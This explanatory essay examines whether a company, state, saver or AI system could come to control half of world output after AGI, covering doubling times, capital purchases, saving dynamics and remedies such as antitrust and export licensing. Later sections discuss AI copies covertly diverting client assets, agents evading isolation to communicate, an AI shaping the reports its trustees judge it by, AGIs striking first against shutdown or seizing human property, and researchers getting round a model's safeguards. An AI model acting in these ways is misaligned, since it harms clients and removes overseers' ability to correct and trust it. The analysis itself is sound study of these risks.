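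These round numbers favour the company. With the IMF's forecast of $128 trillion for world GDP, the same calculation gives $512 trillion for the world's capital, so nine doublings would only equal it. The $1 trillion is also about what the whole world was spending on AI per year in 2026, and Davidson later thought $250 billion was more plausible. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that the company could raise the money by selling popular products while keeping its best technology for itself. It would hardly need money once its robot economy had outgrown everyone else's.

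But the starting amount matters less than the speed of doubling, as the general formula shows:

Years needed = log₂(rest of the world's capital / company's capital) / (company's doublings per year − rest of the world's doublings per year)

A 400-fold gap is 8.6 doublings. If the company's capital doubles every year and everyone else's doubles every three years, closing the gap takes 8.6 / (1 − 1/3), or about 13 years. If the company started with a quarter as much capital, it would need two more doublings, which would take two months at Davidson's monthly pace but three years in this example. A country that already had a quarter of the world's capital would need to gain only 1.6 doublings on everyone else.

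### When the race would start and end

Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI. At that pace, a company with $1 trillion of capital would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, so Davidson thought it unlikely that the company would gain most of the world's physical capital.

The deadline exists because manufacturers learn by making things. If rivals get equally good AI while they still own more factories, they will build more machines in their next doubling than the company has ever built. They will learn more as a result, and their factories will then multiply faster than the company's.

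In a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's essay, a reader asked why Davidson measured the speed of doubling right after AGI, when AI might soon be much more capable. Davidson agreed that it made more sense to measure from the end of a software intelligence explosion. Until then, the company's AI would still be improving, so rivals who reached AGI would not yet have caught up. The company would have better AI and more time for experiments with robots before it needed them to double every month. It could also improve its designs with each generation of machines, while the rest of the world would build a similar number all at once.

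Growth might also accelerate during the race. The reader pointed out that if the company's growth rate doubled with every three doublings, it could start with a doubling time of 2.4 months and still complete nine doublings in about nine months.

In Davidson's revised scenario, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at one month and then shortens. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, or 4% of the $400 trillion it needed. With the acceleration the reader described, it would pass $400 trillion in about four months, provided nobody else's capital grew. Davidson still thought the company would probably fail, but found its success more plausible than before.

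### How fast factories could copy themselves

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also calculates a doubling time of about a year from American industrial statistics. The US government publishes tables showing what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it uses. Steel mills need machinery, for example, and machinery makers need steel. Binder assumes that robots and computers do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Under these assumptions, one mix of industries can grow faster than any other without running short of any input. This is the same steady growth as in the earlier Y = AK example, but calculated from real industry data instead of invented numbers.

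A robot could pay for itself much sooner than that. If it cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and earn back its price in six weeks. Investors would therefore rush to build robots, but this doesn't mean that the number of robots could double every six weeks, because making another robot also takes steel, machine tools and a factory, and wages would fall as robots became common. Robots are also a small part of the capital that Binder's economy needs. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, from the series with the full calculations, the doubling time is still just over two years when robots and computing are both ten times as expensive.

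Industry could grow faster if it stopped using methods designed for expensive human workers. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder removes capital such as offices, which exist only because people work there, and chooses cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Some older methods also become attractive if robot workers are cheap. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery.

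The table applies the formula to these estimates, for a company that starts with $1 trillion against $400 trillion.

| Industry | Doubling time | Time to overtake if the rest stands still | Time to overtake if the rest doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, with some output consumed | 1.2 to 2.2 years | 10 to 19 years | 17 to 71 years |
| Today's methods, with everything reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years | 6 to 10 years | 9 to 17 years |
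| Best existing and older methods | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 6 years | 3 to 7 years |
| Davidson's example | 1 month | 9 months | 9 months |

Only the last row fits within a lead of less than a year. The others would require the company to keep its monopoly on frontier AI for years.

Even a company that won this race might not control half of world output. Binder measures physical quantities because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse if machines made everything. Land and human services would become more expensive by comparison, so a company with most of the world's machines could still produce less than half of output by value. But another LessWrong reader noted that a company with much better labour might not need half of the world's capital.

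### What monthly doubling would require

The fastest wartime expansions were much slower than doubling every month, which means growing 4,096-fold in a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that during the Second World War, American production of synthetic rubber grew 4.65-fold a year and production of tanks 4.47-fold, so both doubled about every five and a half months. The wartime industries could also draw materials and workers from the rest of the economy, while Davidson's company would soon have to double its own supplies every month too.

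Construction is one obstacle. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive gradually, so in a six-month project they wait about three months on average before they produce anything. Binder gives a simple model of such delays:

Growth rate = A × e^(−growth rate × delay)

Here A is how much new capital each unit of capital makes in a year. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would grow eightfold during a three-month delay. To keep up that pace, each machine would have to make eight times as much as it would need to without the delay. The company would need far more productive machines, much faster construction, or both.

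Energy is another obstacle. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder calculates that a power industry using today's solar panels would take about 1.6 years to produce enough energy to replace itself. An economy running on these panels could double at most about once every 17 months. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but quadrupling the economy would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal instead would be disastrous for the climate.

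Mining is less of a problem. Doubling the world's capital would take about as much copper as people have ever mined, and the remaining ore would be of lower grade. But mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth very little.

Better technology might allow much faster growth. Binder designs a solar power system that can be copied quickly, with thin panels that last one year instead of 25. Such a system, including the factories that make it, could double in ten days to a month. But the design assumes decades of engineering progress, which the company's AI would have to achieve very quickly. It also covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips might take longer because their supply chains are long. The fastest algae double in a couple of hours, which shows that self-replication can be very fast, but they are a poor guide to how fast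 factories could multiply because they can't generate electricity or form large, stable structures.

Chips might be the hardest part to speed up. A reader of Binder's series argued that money might not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, but conceded that the data might hide a bottleneck. An input can be hard to replace even if it makes up a small share of total cost. Kokotajlo thought a company with superhuman AI could build its own chipmaking machines in less than six months, without relying on ASML. Davidson answered that ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output, so copying them would take many months even with far more efficient methods. That delay could use up the company's whole lead.

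The company would also have to start from today's economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools. Binder estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 2* that, after full automation, American energy production would take about four years to double and about two more to double again.

A simpler model in the same essay suggests money would not be the main obstacle. If investors put 13% of American GDP into a fully automated industry each year, and the industry reinvested everything it made, it would match the size of today's American economy in about five years. With 0.1% of GDP, or roughly $33 billion a year, it would take about 12 years. Google already invests more than that, but its competitors could too if they had equally good AI. If capital doubled every year, a company that started six months before an equal rival would be only 1.4 times the rival's size.

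### What robots can do, and how many there are

Robots were nowhere near running factories on their own in 2026. Denain and Rivière wrote in April that most humanoid robots couldn't do much useful work, and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Binder reports that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. By August, leading Chinese manufacturers were using humanoids on trial factory lines (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). At a robotics conference in Beijing that month, humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt at a company's own stand, which is weak evidence that they could do the job reliably for a whole shift.

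Other kinds of robot are much more common than humanoids:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, about 78% of them in China (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). Other counts vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's figure at more than 40,000. Differing definitions may explain part of the difference. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree, for example, excludes wheeled robots from its total of about 18,000 humanoids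 made (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026). All the counts show rapid growth. The bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026).

Better software would not immediately produce more robots. Humanoids need precise gears called reducers at their joints, and the world makes enough of some types for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible. A robot that worked around the clock could replace about four people, so 10 million could replace 40 million workers, a little over 1% of the world's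 total.

If Davidson's revised starting stock of $250 billion consisted entirely of robots at $30,000 each, it would contain about 8 million of them. To get that many, one company would have to take nearly all the robots the world made in a year, even if production were near the top of the plausible range. But Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories. They leave out robots that build robots and superhuman AI that directs the work, both of which would speed up production.

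A large company could run factories on this scale. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 staff.

China is better placed than the United States to build physical capital. A new factory there can take six to nine months to build if spending is unlimited, compared with two years or more in most Western countries, although Western companies could convert existing car plants in six to ten months. Chinese robot makers also have many of their suppliers nearby. So if several countries had similar AI, America's lead in compute might matter less than China's ability to build machines.

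### Buying instead of building

A company that built new capital would need more than the $400 trillion that others own to own most of the world's total. If it bought existing capital instead, it would need only a little over $200 trillion, because each purchase also reduces what others own. Buying that much at $1 trillion a year would still take about 200 years, even if prices never rose.

Buying control of companies is cheaper than buying everything they own. Suppose a company has financed half its assets with debt. Its shares are then worth half as much as the assets, and someone who buys just over half the shares can control the company for about a quarter of the assets' value. If all of the world's capital belonged to companies like this, controlling half of it would cost about $50 trillion, or 40% of a year's world output.

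No lender could easily provide that much, but an AI company could pay with its own shares. If investors valued the company at $5 trillion and it issued new shares to buy half of the world's capital, worth $200 trillion, its original shareholders would own only 2.4% of the combined company. They would lose control unless their shares carried extra votes. The sellers would also have to believe that the new shares were worth what they gave up.

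A stock-market boom could also help a company finance new factories, even if share prices later fell. In a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, optimism about AI raises share prices, and the higher prices help finance new capital. That capital remains after investors learn the prices were too high. But if they learn this too soon, the economy never builds enough capital.

A single buyer on this scale would drive up prices. If prices rose steadily and had doubled by the time the buyer owned half of the world's capital, assets originally worth $200 trillion would cost $300 trillion. Competing buyers would push prices up further. Binder expects that once AGI arrived, investors would outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. Owners who expected robots to make their factories more profitable would also demand higher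 prices.

Much of the world's capital would do little to speed up the company's growth. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but Binder notes that most are in areas like housing, shops, offices and health care. Even if builders could reuse the parts of these assets perfectly, energy production would double only a few months sooner. A company that bought apartment blocks would collect rent, which counts towards its share of world output, but it couldn't use the buildings to make robots.

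Some assets are also not for sale. Governments own many roads and power stations, and many countries limit foreign ownership of airlines, farmland and defence companies. They can block other purchases on security grounds. An AI company could buy companies in its own country more easily, but even the largest economy produces only about a quarter of world output.

Buying a few crucial suppliers would be much cheaper. A company that controlled most of the world's reducers or machine tools could expand its own production and slow down its rivals. This advantage might not last long with reducers, which are much easier to make than chips. Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. But a brief advantage might be enough for a company that needed only a few months' head start.

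## How saving could concentrate ownership, and whether an AI system could be the owner

An owner could also slowly gain a larger share of world output without having better technology than anyone else. If nearly all income comes from capital, whoever reinvests the largest fraction of their own income will own a growing share of the world's machines and buildings, and so receive a growing share of what they produce.

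The growth gap is then the return on capital multiplied by the difference in saving rates. Suppose one owner has 1% of the world's capital, about $4 trillion by Forethought's estimate, and saves 90% of the returns while everyone else saves 25%. If capital earns 20% a year after wear and tear, the owner's holdings grow 18% a year and everyone else's grow 5%. With that gap of 13 percentage points, the owner's share rises from 1% to half in about 35 years. At a 5% return, the gap is 3.25 points and the same rise takes about 141 years.

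| Starting share | Owner saves | Others save | Years to half at a 20% return | Years to half at a 5% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 25% | 35 | 141 |
| 1% | 100% | 25% | 31 | 123 |
| 1% | 90% | 75% | 153 | 613 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 25% | 53 | 213 |

The result depends heavily on how little the others save. At a 20% return, people who save a quarter of their returns spend 15% of their wealth every year. In a common economic model, people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year, equal to their impatience (the lowest yearly return that would persuade them to put off spending). If the owner's impatience is 3% and everyone else's is 5%, the owner's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than theirs whatever capital earns, and the owner takes 230 years to reach half. So higher returns speed up concentration only if everyone else spends a larger part of the extra income than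 the owner does.

### Why the most patient saver ends up with all the capital

The mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that society would split in two, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) confirmed this for an economy in a steady state. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) proved a stronger version, in which the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time, whatever each household started with.

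Suppose one household has an impatience of 3% and all the others 5%. While machines are scarce and earn 8%, everyone saves. As machines multiply and the number of workers stays fixed, each new machine adds less and the return falls. Once it drops below 5%, the others start spending down their wealth. The patient household keeps buying machines until the return reaches 3%, and by then nobody else has any capital left.

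The proof assumes that households live forever, never become more or less impatient, foresee all future prices and cannot borrow. It also assumes that each household is too small to influence prices, which is hard to reconcile with one household ending up owning everything. In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), impatience can change and households take account of one another's saving, and all of them keep some capital. The result also depends on how the model treats time. Mitra and Sorger note that when it moves in separate periods, the most patient household can repeatedly run out of capital.

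Two other features of the result matter more for whether a single actor could reach half of world output. First, one household must be more patient than all the others. If twenty foundations were equally patient, they would share the capital, and none would necessarily own close to half. Second, the most patient household ends up owning only the capital, while everyone else still earns wages. Capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries, so even an owner of all of it would have received less than half of their output.

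### Will capital earn nearly all income?

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that AI will remove this limit. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth concentrates because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because tools are worth little without workers to use them. When the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose, which kept inequality from spiralling. They argue that once robots can do the work, extra machines will stay useful without extra people, so this will no longer happen. Nearly everything would then eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition and saved most, or to their heirs.

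Ownership would already be very unequal at the start. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares held by households, and ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated. Trammell and Patel also expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, because small investors can't buy into many fast-growing private firms. Such firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. In the example above, an owner who earned 6% while everyone else earned 5% would reach half in 111 years instead of 141.

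Growiec and colleagues also expect capital's share of income to approach 100%, but in their baseline, everyone's capital grows at the same rate, so incomes become only as unequal as ownership is today. The two forecasts differ in whether some owners persistently save or earn more than others.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a great deal, but argues that labour's share would fall to zero only if people had no comparative advantage in anything or capital kept growing without limit. Capital can keep growing only if its return stays high enough to cover depreciation and the return savers want, and fast progress raises depreciation by making machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, a new machine must earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If returns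 fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

If this objection is right, a dominant saver could still reach half of all income, but it would take longer. If capital's share settled at 70%, an owner would need 71% of the capital to receive half of all income. With the saving rates of 90% and 25%, reaching that share would take 42 years at a 20% return and 170 years at 5%. The 5% return fits Albrecht's argument better, because he expects accumulation to continue until savers earn only about 3% to 5% after depreciation.

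Ben Thompson expects people to keep wanting things made by other people. His Stratechery article *AI and the Human Condition* notes that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, while new kinds of work appeared that nobody had foreseen. His examples of lasting human work include art, podcasts and everything that surrounds courtship. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell says that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model with sufficiently advanced automation. Machines would outnumber people and so earn more in total, much as non-Italians together earn more than Italians.

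Thompson's argument also weakens as heavy savers come to own more of the economy. If the world saved 90% of its income and machines made all the new machines, consumers would spend only 10%. Human artists and podcasters together could not earn more than that 10%, however much people preferred their work.

During the transition, workers' savings would slow the concentration of ownership. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) examine when automation could continue without these savings. They call this point "breakaway", when saving out of the income from machines and AI labour covers all the investment that further automation needs. In their model, more automation can bring breakaway closer even if it reduces output, because it moves income towards the owners whose saving funds this investment. Wages need not disappear at breakaway, and average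 pay in the remaining jobs could even rise.

### What breaks up fortunes

Few fortunes have compounded for a century without interruption. Governments tax them, heirs divide them, and owners spend them, give them away or invest them badly.

Dividing wealth among heirs can prevent any one of them from owning half of the world's capital when returns are low. Suppose the owner in the main example has two heirs, each of them has two more, and each generation lasts 30 years. At a 20% return, one heir would still reach half after about 42 years. At a 5% return, no heir ever would. Growth within a generation would only make up for the split, so the largest share would level off just below 40%.

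Trammell and Patel expect this limit on concentration to weaken. Families can already set up trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital, and AI might make such commitments easier to enforce. People might also live much longer. Giving money away doesn't necessarily disperse it either, since a foundation can save for a very long time. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year. At a 5% return that would stop them from growing, but at a 20% return they could still reinvest three quarters of their earnings.

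Bad investments are harder to rule out. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet that wins the amount staked 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow fastest in the long run, the investor would stake 20% of their wealth each time, and that wealth would typically grow 2% per bet. An investor who staked half would typically lose about 3% per bet, and one who staked everything would have a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate, people who invest roughly by the Kelly rule end up with almost all the wealth. But that result is about those investors as a group, and it doesn't imply that any one of them will outgrow the others.

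*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models several of these forces together. In the simulation, some households persistently earn higher returns than others, but deaths break up fortunes and workers buy shares out of their wages. Without redistribution, the richest 1% end up with about 24% of household wealth, roughly the present level in rich countries. Full automation would remove the wages that pay for those shares, so the simulation probably understates how far wealth could concentrate after AGI.

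Wossnig also simulates a country that rents its AI from abroad and pays licence fees worth about an eighth of its output. Foreigners gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital, and nearly all of it if the fees rise towards half of output. An AI supplier could combine the two routes by using its fees to buy its customers' factories. Whether this produced one dominant owner would depend on how many suppliers shared the fees.

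### Could the owner be an AI system?

An AI system might fit the description of Ramsey's patient saver better than any family does. It has no children to divide its fortune, needn't die, and has no use for houses or holidays. If capital earns 20%, though, an owner who saves everything reaches half only four years sooner in the table than one who saves 90%. An AI's larger advantage would be its ability to keep the same policy for a century.

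AI is not inherently patient. A system trained to finish today's tasks might not try to own anything. Running an AI also costs money, and developers replace their models every few months, so a model with the goal of accumulating wealth would need its successors to share that goal.

Under American law an AI system is property, so it cannot own anything in its own name. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids state bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. Companies can own property, but Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that the rules for limited liability companies would let an AI control one. The founder would write an agreement that binds the company to do whatever the AI decides, and then withdraw as its only member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

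A simpler route, which needs no gap in the law, is for a person or a foundation to own the assets and approve whatever the AI recommends. The owner is in control as long as they would notice bad advice and reject it. But suppose a foundation's AI proposes 10,000 trades a day, has outperformed every human adviser for twenty years, and wrote the reports that the trustees use to judge it. The trustees could still legally dismiss it, but they might be unable to tell when they should.

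Human owners might also lose ground without anyone cheating them. A comment under Trammell and Patel's essay cites Beren Millidge's argument in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital that existing owners don't hold. Someone who owned every railway in 1900 would have missed most of what cars and computers later earned. An index fund can't include assets its managers haven't heard of, and AI systems would probably learn of them first. This would give AI investors higher returns, but ownership would shift to them only if they could keep the profits.

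### The argument over AI property rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also wrote the case against a natural monopoly in AI, think the law should let some AI systems keep what they earn. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they describe people and an AGI with different goals as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch the AI off or retrain it, so it has reason to strike first, and people who know this have reason to do the same. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Both sides could then profit from trading for years, and either would lose that trade by attacking.

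This argument is stronger if the AI is patient, because a patient AI gives more weight to future gains from trade. Suppose trade with people is worth 10 a year to an AI, and seizing their property would bring a one-time gain of 150. An AI that discounts the future at 5% a year values the trade at 200, so it keeps trading. But if people had less to offer and the trade were worth only 5 a year, the AI would value it at 100 and would gain more by seizing the property.

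Saving could concentrate ownership in AI systems themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, argues that AIs with the right to own capital would end up with all of it, even if they respected human property throughout. They might later agree among themselves to take what people had left, which Mowshowitz compares to the many times societies have expropriated groups that were wealthy but had lost their power. But he also thinks AI systems without property rights would find it very hard to do business, so denying them those rights would have drawbacks too.

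Property rights therefore address the early danger that Salib and Goldstein describe better than the later one. They give a new AGI a reason to cooperate while people still own most things and can offer it a lot, but they protect people much less once AI systems own most of the world's capital and need little from anyone else.

Mowshowitz and Thompson both doubt that today's property law would survive AI this capable. If it didn't, the calculation about saving would no longer apply, because an owner's share would depend on who could enforce a claim.

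### When millions of copies count as one owner

Suppose copies of one model manage the savings of a hundred million clients. Together, the copies might manage more than half of the world's capital, but that alone would not make the model its owner. If each copy works for its own client, the copies compete with one another, and the profits go to the hundred million clients.

Similar behaviour isn't enough to make the copies a single actor. If every copy misread the same news and sold the same shares, prices would crash, but nobody would have decided where the money went. The copies would act as one only if something overrode the clients' separate interests. Their developer could do this with an update or a hidden instruction, in which case the developer would be the actor. Training could also have given all the copies a shared goal of their own.

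Copies with a shared goal might not need to communicate, because each could work out that the others, being built the same way, would make the same decision in the same situation. Communication would make more complicated plans possible, and the OpenAI agents that set up their own message board in July 2026 show that attempts to isolate agents can fail. But different clients' instructions, memories and extra training would make the copies less alike, and a copy that stopped cooperating could expose the rest.

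The copies could steal gradually. If they managed all of the world's capital and diverted 1% of each client's assets every year to a fund for a common purpose, the fund would hold half of that capital after 69 years, assuming it earned the same return as the clients' assets. An openly charged management fee of 1% would have the same effect if the recipient reinvested all of it. For an AI to be the owner, though, the fee would have to stay under the AI's control instead of going to its developer's shareholders.

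### Losing control without any single owner

People could also lose control of the economy even if no AI owned much of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human authors and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and competition penalises any that hold back from using AI. No AI has to plan a takeover, and each step can look sensible to the people who take it.

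In such a world, people might still legally own every company. But the AI systems running them could have different goals and answer to nobody in particular. No actor would then control half of world output, and people as a whole might not control it either.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They accept that people would no longer be necessary for production, but argue that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which may remain widespread. Governments could also redistribute more easily than today, because they would no longer need to reward people for working hard.

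A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in a comment under their essay that engineered viruses are a far greater threat to people than to a state that runs on machines. Such a government would have good reason to watch its population closely or keep it small. The comment adds that control of the state rests on human officials, police and soldiers, the possibility of revolt, and elections, and that AI would weaken all of these at about the same time as it replaced workers.

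That reply is convincing about threats of violence but less so about elections, because elections don't depend directly on voters being useful. Much depends on whether AI systems reliably follow the instructions of the people they work for. If they do, citizens and shareholders could have their own AI systems watch the institutions and warn them early. But a company that stopped to consult people might still lose business to one that didn't.

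## What could stop or reverse such a concentration

An actor that reached half of world output could lose its position in two ways. Its share could shrink as rivals copied its technology and its machines wore out, or others could deliberately reduce its share by taxing the actor, breaking it up, refusing to trade with it or attacking it, if they were willing to accept the losses. Both happened to Standard Oil, which refined about 90% of American oil in the 1880s. New oil fields and new competitors had cut its share to less than two thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up.

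### How each kind of lead wears away

Every route to controlling half of world output depends on some kind of lead, and without intervention these leads would fade at very different speeds.

| What the lead rests on | What would wear it away | What others could do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | New chips outnumber old ones. At recent growth rates, an owner of 60% that stopped buying would lose its majority in about ten weeks. | Refuse to sell it chips or electricity |
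| A better model | Rivals copy it or discover the same methods. Open-weight models were about four months behind in 2026. | Make the developer share the model |
| Patents | They expire, usually 20 years after filing. | Order the owner to license them |
| Faster growth | Growth slows near the limits of technology, and followers reach the same limits later. | Form a larger trading bloc |
| Factories and robots | They wear out, and rivals with equally good AI build more. | Seize them or divide them up |
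| Saving | Owners divide, spend or lose their fortunes. | Tax the owner |

An actor could keep its position by using a short-lived lead to gain a longer-lived one. A few months' lead in AI models is worth little once rivals catch up, but a company that used those months to build most of the world's factories would still own the factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a leader could also buy scarce minerals or the best sites for power stations before anyone else saw their value, file huge numbers of patents, or use its influence to shape regulation. In an economy that doubled every year, output would grow about a millionfold before a 20-year patent expired.

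### Remedies against a firm

Forethought expects that a company close to such dominance would lobby against intervention, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government depend on its services. The government would have strong reasons to act, because a company with that much industry could turn it into military power.

Breaking up a dominant AI company would probably take years. The American government sued Standard Oil in November 1906, and the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up in May 1911. A firm whose output doubled every year would grow about 23-fold during a case of that length. The recent case over Google's search engine was no faster. The government sued in October 2020, and a judge found in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly but declined in September 2025 to make it sell its Chrome browser. American law also lets a firm keep a monopoly that it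 won by making a better product, so the government has to show that the firm excluded its rivals unfairly.

Breaking up a company doesn't necessarily disperse its ownership. Standard Oil became 34 companies, but each shareholder received shares in all of them. Rockefeller had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, so he came away with about a quarter of each successor, and he grew richer as their share prices rose. If one person held most of the votes in every successor, the companies would still be a single actor.

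An AI company would be easier to divide than an oil company in one respect, because a court could give each successor a complete copy of the same model, while a refinery can go to only one. The successors would then start with equal technology and compete on everything else.

Taxes could stop one fortune from growing faster than everyone else's. In the earlier example, one owner saves 90% of the returns on capital while everyone else saves 25%. A 72% income tax on that owner alone would keep the owner's share of the world's capital constant, whatever the rate of return, because saving 90% of the remaining 28% means saving about 25% of the total, the same as everyone else. But if the government invested the tax revenue instead of spending it, the government's share of the world's capital would rise.

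A tax would be less effective against a firm whose factories copied themselves quickly. If a firm could double its capital every month and paid half of its new output in tax, it would still grow about 130-fold in a year.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI developer to donate part of its profits if they ever reached an extraordinary level, such as 1% of world output. If a company promised half of everything above that level and later earned profits equal to 30% of world output, it would owe 14.5% of world output a year. Signing costs little while such profits seem unlikely, but someone would still have to enforce the promise against the richest company in history. Even if the company paid, it would still control production.

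Most public stakes in companies give the public some of the profits but not control. The US government, for example, took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 but agreed not to take a seat on its board. A government needs most of the votes or a veto to change who directs a company's output.

A government can take control of a company's assets immediately by expropriating them, but only if it can reach them. During the 1970s, many oil-producing countries took over the wells that Western companies owned on their territory. A country could seize an AI company's robot factories in the same way, and a company with factories in fifty countries would face this risk from fifty governments. But if the AI that runs a factory is in a data centre abroad, seizing the factory doesn't give the government control of the AI.

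### How the US government forced two AI models offline

Governments can also require a licence before a developer lets people use a model. The US government required this of Anthropic in June 2026, which is the best evidence so far of how much power a state has over a leading AI developer.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit one.

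On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help test them, and compute for government research.

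The government did all this without a new law or a trial, using an "is informed" letter, which requires one named company to apply for a licence before it exports a product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export law clearly applies to a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, but it is much less clear that a foreigner who uses a model over the internet is receiving an export.

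The order may have influenced other developers too. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and the government approved a general release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

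This is much weaker evidence about what a government could do to a firm with half of world output. Anthropic's value added was at most about 0.02% of world output later that year. At that rate, even closing the whole company for 19 days would have cost about $1.5 billion, compared with more than $3 trillion for a firm with half of today's world output.

Anthropic's customers also had alternatives. When Anthropic tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese open-weight model, they found the same flaws as Fable 5 did. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that this made the order hard to sustain. An order against a monopolist would deny customers the technology more completely, but it would also harm them more, so a government might hesitate to issue one.

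The government also didn't try to make Anthropic smaller. The company kept its weights, its chips and its older products, and the order didn't stop its American staff from using the new models for research. Its revenue grew 47% in the following quarter. Because Anthropic complied, the case doesn't show whether the government could have won in court or overcome a company that refused.

### Why a dominant state is harder to check

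A government can tax a firm or break it up, but no court or regulator could do the same to a state with half of world output. Other countries would have to restrain it by restricting trade or using force.

Suppose a state has 60% of world output and every other country joins an embargo against it. If the embargo reduces their own output by a tenth, it must reduce the leader's by 40% to bring the leader down to half of the new world total. The others could do that much damage only if the leader still needed something from them, such as chipmaking machines. Each country would also be tempted to keep trading with the leader while its partners bore the losses.

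Nuclear weapons can deter a state however large its economy is, but using them to slow its growth would invite retaliation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how rapid growth could upset this balance. A country that expected to fall hopelessly behind might attack while it still had a chance. A leading country that developed effective missile defences could strike first without fearing retaliation.

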